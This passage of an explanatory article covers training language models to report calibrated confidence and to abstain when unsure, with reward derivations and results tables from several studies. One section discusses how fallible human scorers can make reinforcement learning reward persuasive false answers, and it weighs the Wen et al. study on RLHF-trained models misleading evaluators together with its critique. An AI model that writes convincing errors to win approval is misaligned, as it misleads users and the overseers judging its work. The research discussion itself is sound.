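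p − [p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²] = p² − (q − p)²

The second term is zero when q equals p, so the model does best by stating its true chance of being right. The remaining term, p², is highest for the most probable answer. In the birth-year example, "1931, 40 per cent confident" has an expected reward of 0.16, and "1932, 25 per cent confident" has one of about 0.06. Claiming 99 per cent confidence in 1931 would lower the expected reward for that answer to −0.19.

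Some penalties that favour honest confidence don't favour the best answer. Suppose we replace the Brier score with the logarithmic loss used in imitation training. The expected reward for "1931, 40 per cent confident" is then 0.4 − 0.67, or −0.27. A model would earn more by naming a year that was certainly wrong and stating a confidence of 0, which has an expected reward of 0. Damani and colleagues prove that the combination works with penalties like the Brier score, which can't grow without limit.

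Qwen2.5-7B was trained on 20,000 questions that each came with eight paragraphs of text. None, one or both of the paragraphs needed for the answer had been removed, so the model had to detect when its evidence was incomplete.

| | Accuracy, trained task | Calibration error, trained task | Accuracy, six other tasks | Calibration error, six other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
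| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Reward with the Brier score | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The model trained with the right-or-wrong reward was correct 63 per cent of the time and had a calibration error of 37 points, as one would expect if it always gave a confidence near 100 per cent. Its stated confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. Adding the Brier score to the reward fixed this almost completely on the trained task, with hardly any loss of accuracy.

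On other tasks the improvement was partial, and an average gap of 21 points between confidence and accuracy would still mislead a user. Low confidence also prevents confident fabrication only if the user sees it. If an application shows only the answer, the user still reads "1931" with no sign of doubt.

### One model for many thresholds

A fixed penalty for wrong answers sets one level of risk for all of a model's answers. Someone doing a pub quiz may want every guess, while a pharmacist may want only answers that are almost certainly right. Kalai and colleagues' proposal to state a target in the prompt would let one model serve both. An earlier attempt to train a model this way, called Explicit Risk Thresholding, failed because the model abstained equally often whatever target the prompt gave.

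*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) traces the failure to a detail of GRPO. After subtracting the group's average, GRPO divides each score by the group's standard deviation. In the group with six errors and two abstentions, this gives the abstentions +1.73 and the errors −0.58. If the penalty is 9 instead of 1, the differences are nine times as large, but so is the standard deviation, so the results are the same. Requiring 90 per cent certainty therefore trains the model exactly as requiring 50 per cent does. The size of the penalty affects the results only in groups that contain all three of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, and these were rare.

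He and colleagues leave out the division, but the large penalties at high targets then dominate training and make it unstable. To counter this, they multiply all rewards for a target t by (1 − t)^b. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number doesn't change whether the expected reward for answering is positive, so the threshold stays at t. They raise b from 0 to 1 during training, which gives a strong signal at the start and more stability later.

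With these changes, a model with 4 billion parameters learned to follow the target. When the target rose from 10 to 90 per cent, the model's abstention rate rose from about 19 to 49 per cent, averaged over eight tests, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68 to 81 per cent, still short of the 90 per cent requested. On competition maths, where He and colleagues varied the target one percentage point at a time, raising the target removed wrong answers much faster than right ones.

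### Scorers who can be fooled

All these experiments use questions with a known answer, so the scorer can spot a fabrication. Human evaluators often can't. Suppose they accept every correct answer, but also accept a false one with probability f. If t is the threshold that the penalty was meant to set, answering now pays whenever p exceeds

(t − f)/(1 − f)

With a penalty of 3 for a false answer, the model is meant to answer only when it is more than 75 per cent confident. If evaluators miss half of the false answers, that threshold drops to 50 per cent. With a penalty of 1 and the same miss rate, it drops to zero, and the model does best by always answering. A model can also make evaluators miss more false answers by writing more persuasively, so training on human approval may reward convincing errors.

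*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, by Wen and colleagues (2024), reported that this happens unintentionally. In its experiments on reading comprehension and programming, reinforcement learning made models better at persuading human evaluators that their answers were right, but no better at the tasks. Other researchers have often cited it as evidence that ordinary training on human feedback produces misleading models.

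Researchers who later re-ran part of the work found serious problems in the code. In the reading task, the model had to choose between two answers to a question about a long story and argue for its choice. But the software cut the stories to 482 tokens, so the model usually didn't see the passage it needed. The reward model that scored the arguments didn't see the story at all. After training, the model gave the same letter, A or B, about 98 per cent of the time. In the programming task, the software cut off roughly 30 per cent of the problem descriptions.

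The critics repeated the reading experiment but gave both models the full story, switched to a model that could read longer texts, and let it reason before answering. Accuracy now rose with the reward, whereas it had fallen slightly in the original setup. When they brought back the shortened stories and kept their other changes, accuracy was much lower but still didn't fall as the reward rose, so the missing text can't explain all of the original result. They re-ran only one of the settings and did not repeat the tests with human evaluators.

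Wen and colleagues replied that shortening long inputs is common practice, and that withholding the story from the reward model imitates evaluators who have no time to read it. Even if they are right, the experiment is a special case, because the model lacked the information to answer and the scorer couldn't check what it wrote, which left almost nothing to reward except a persuasive argument. The experiment fairly represents what happens when f is close to 1, but it is little evidence of how high f is in ordinary training. The critics do accept that rewarding human approval creates some incentive to mislead.

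### Where models still fail

The weakest results in He and colleagues' experiments are on the kind of question that most often leads to fabrication. When required to answer every question, their larger model, with 30 billion parameters, got 8.3 per cent right on SimpleQA Verified, a set of short questions about obscure facts, and 20.0 per cent right on AA-Omniscience, which tests knowledge across many fields.

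He and colleagues measured how far accuracy on the answered questions fell short of each of ten targets, from 0 to 90 per cent, and averaged the shortfalls. A model that was always wrong would have an average shortfall of 45 points.

| Average shortfall from the target, 30-billion model | Right-or-wrong reward | Reward with confidence targets |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 1.4 points | 0.3 points |
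| AA-Omniscience | 26.5 points | 20.9 points |
| SimpleQA Verified | 37.2 points | 36.8 points |

On SimpleQA Verified, training with targets made almost no difference by this measure. The model's average score did improve from −0.31 to −0.13, on a scale where abstaining on everything scores 0, so it must have given far fewer wrong answers. But the answers it still gave were hardly more likely to be right. It seems to have learned that such questions are risky without learning to pick out the few it could answer. He and colleagues suggest that errors on these tests more often come from missing facts, so a confidence target can help less. A larger model would know more of the answers and might better separate the questions it can answer from those it can't.

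Commercial models still make confident errors. In May 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked three popular models, without web search, for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation, which was completed in 2001. Each gave a different wrong title and a wrong year. ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, dated the dissertation to 2002, DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 placed it at Harvard in 2005, and Meta's Llama 4 Scout placed it at MIT in 2007. Reasoning helped R1 count letters, but R1 cannot use reasoning to derive a title it never learned.

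In July 2026, Hu and colleagues reported results for newer models, also with web search switched off. Besides the questions about similar scientists, they wrote 500 everyday choices in which an obvious cue points to the wrong option. In a typical case, someone asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away to wash their car. The short distance suggests walking, but the car has to be there to be washed. Gemini chose wrongly in 3.6 per cent of cases, GPT in 8.8, Claude in 16.2 and DeepSeek in 36.4. These are errors of reasoning about facts in the prompt, so a penalty for guessing would help only if the model noticed that its first answer was doubtful. Every question required a choice, so the error rates don't show how often the models would have abstained if allowed.
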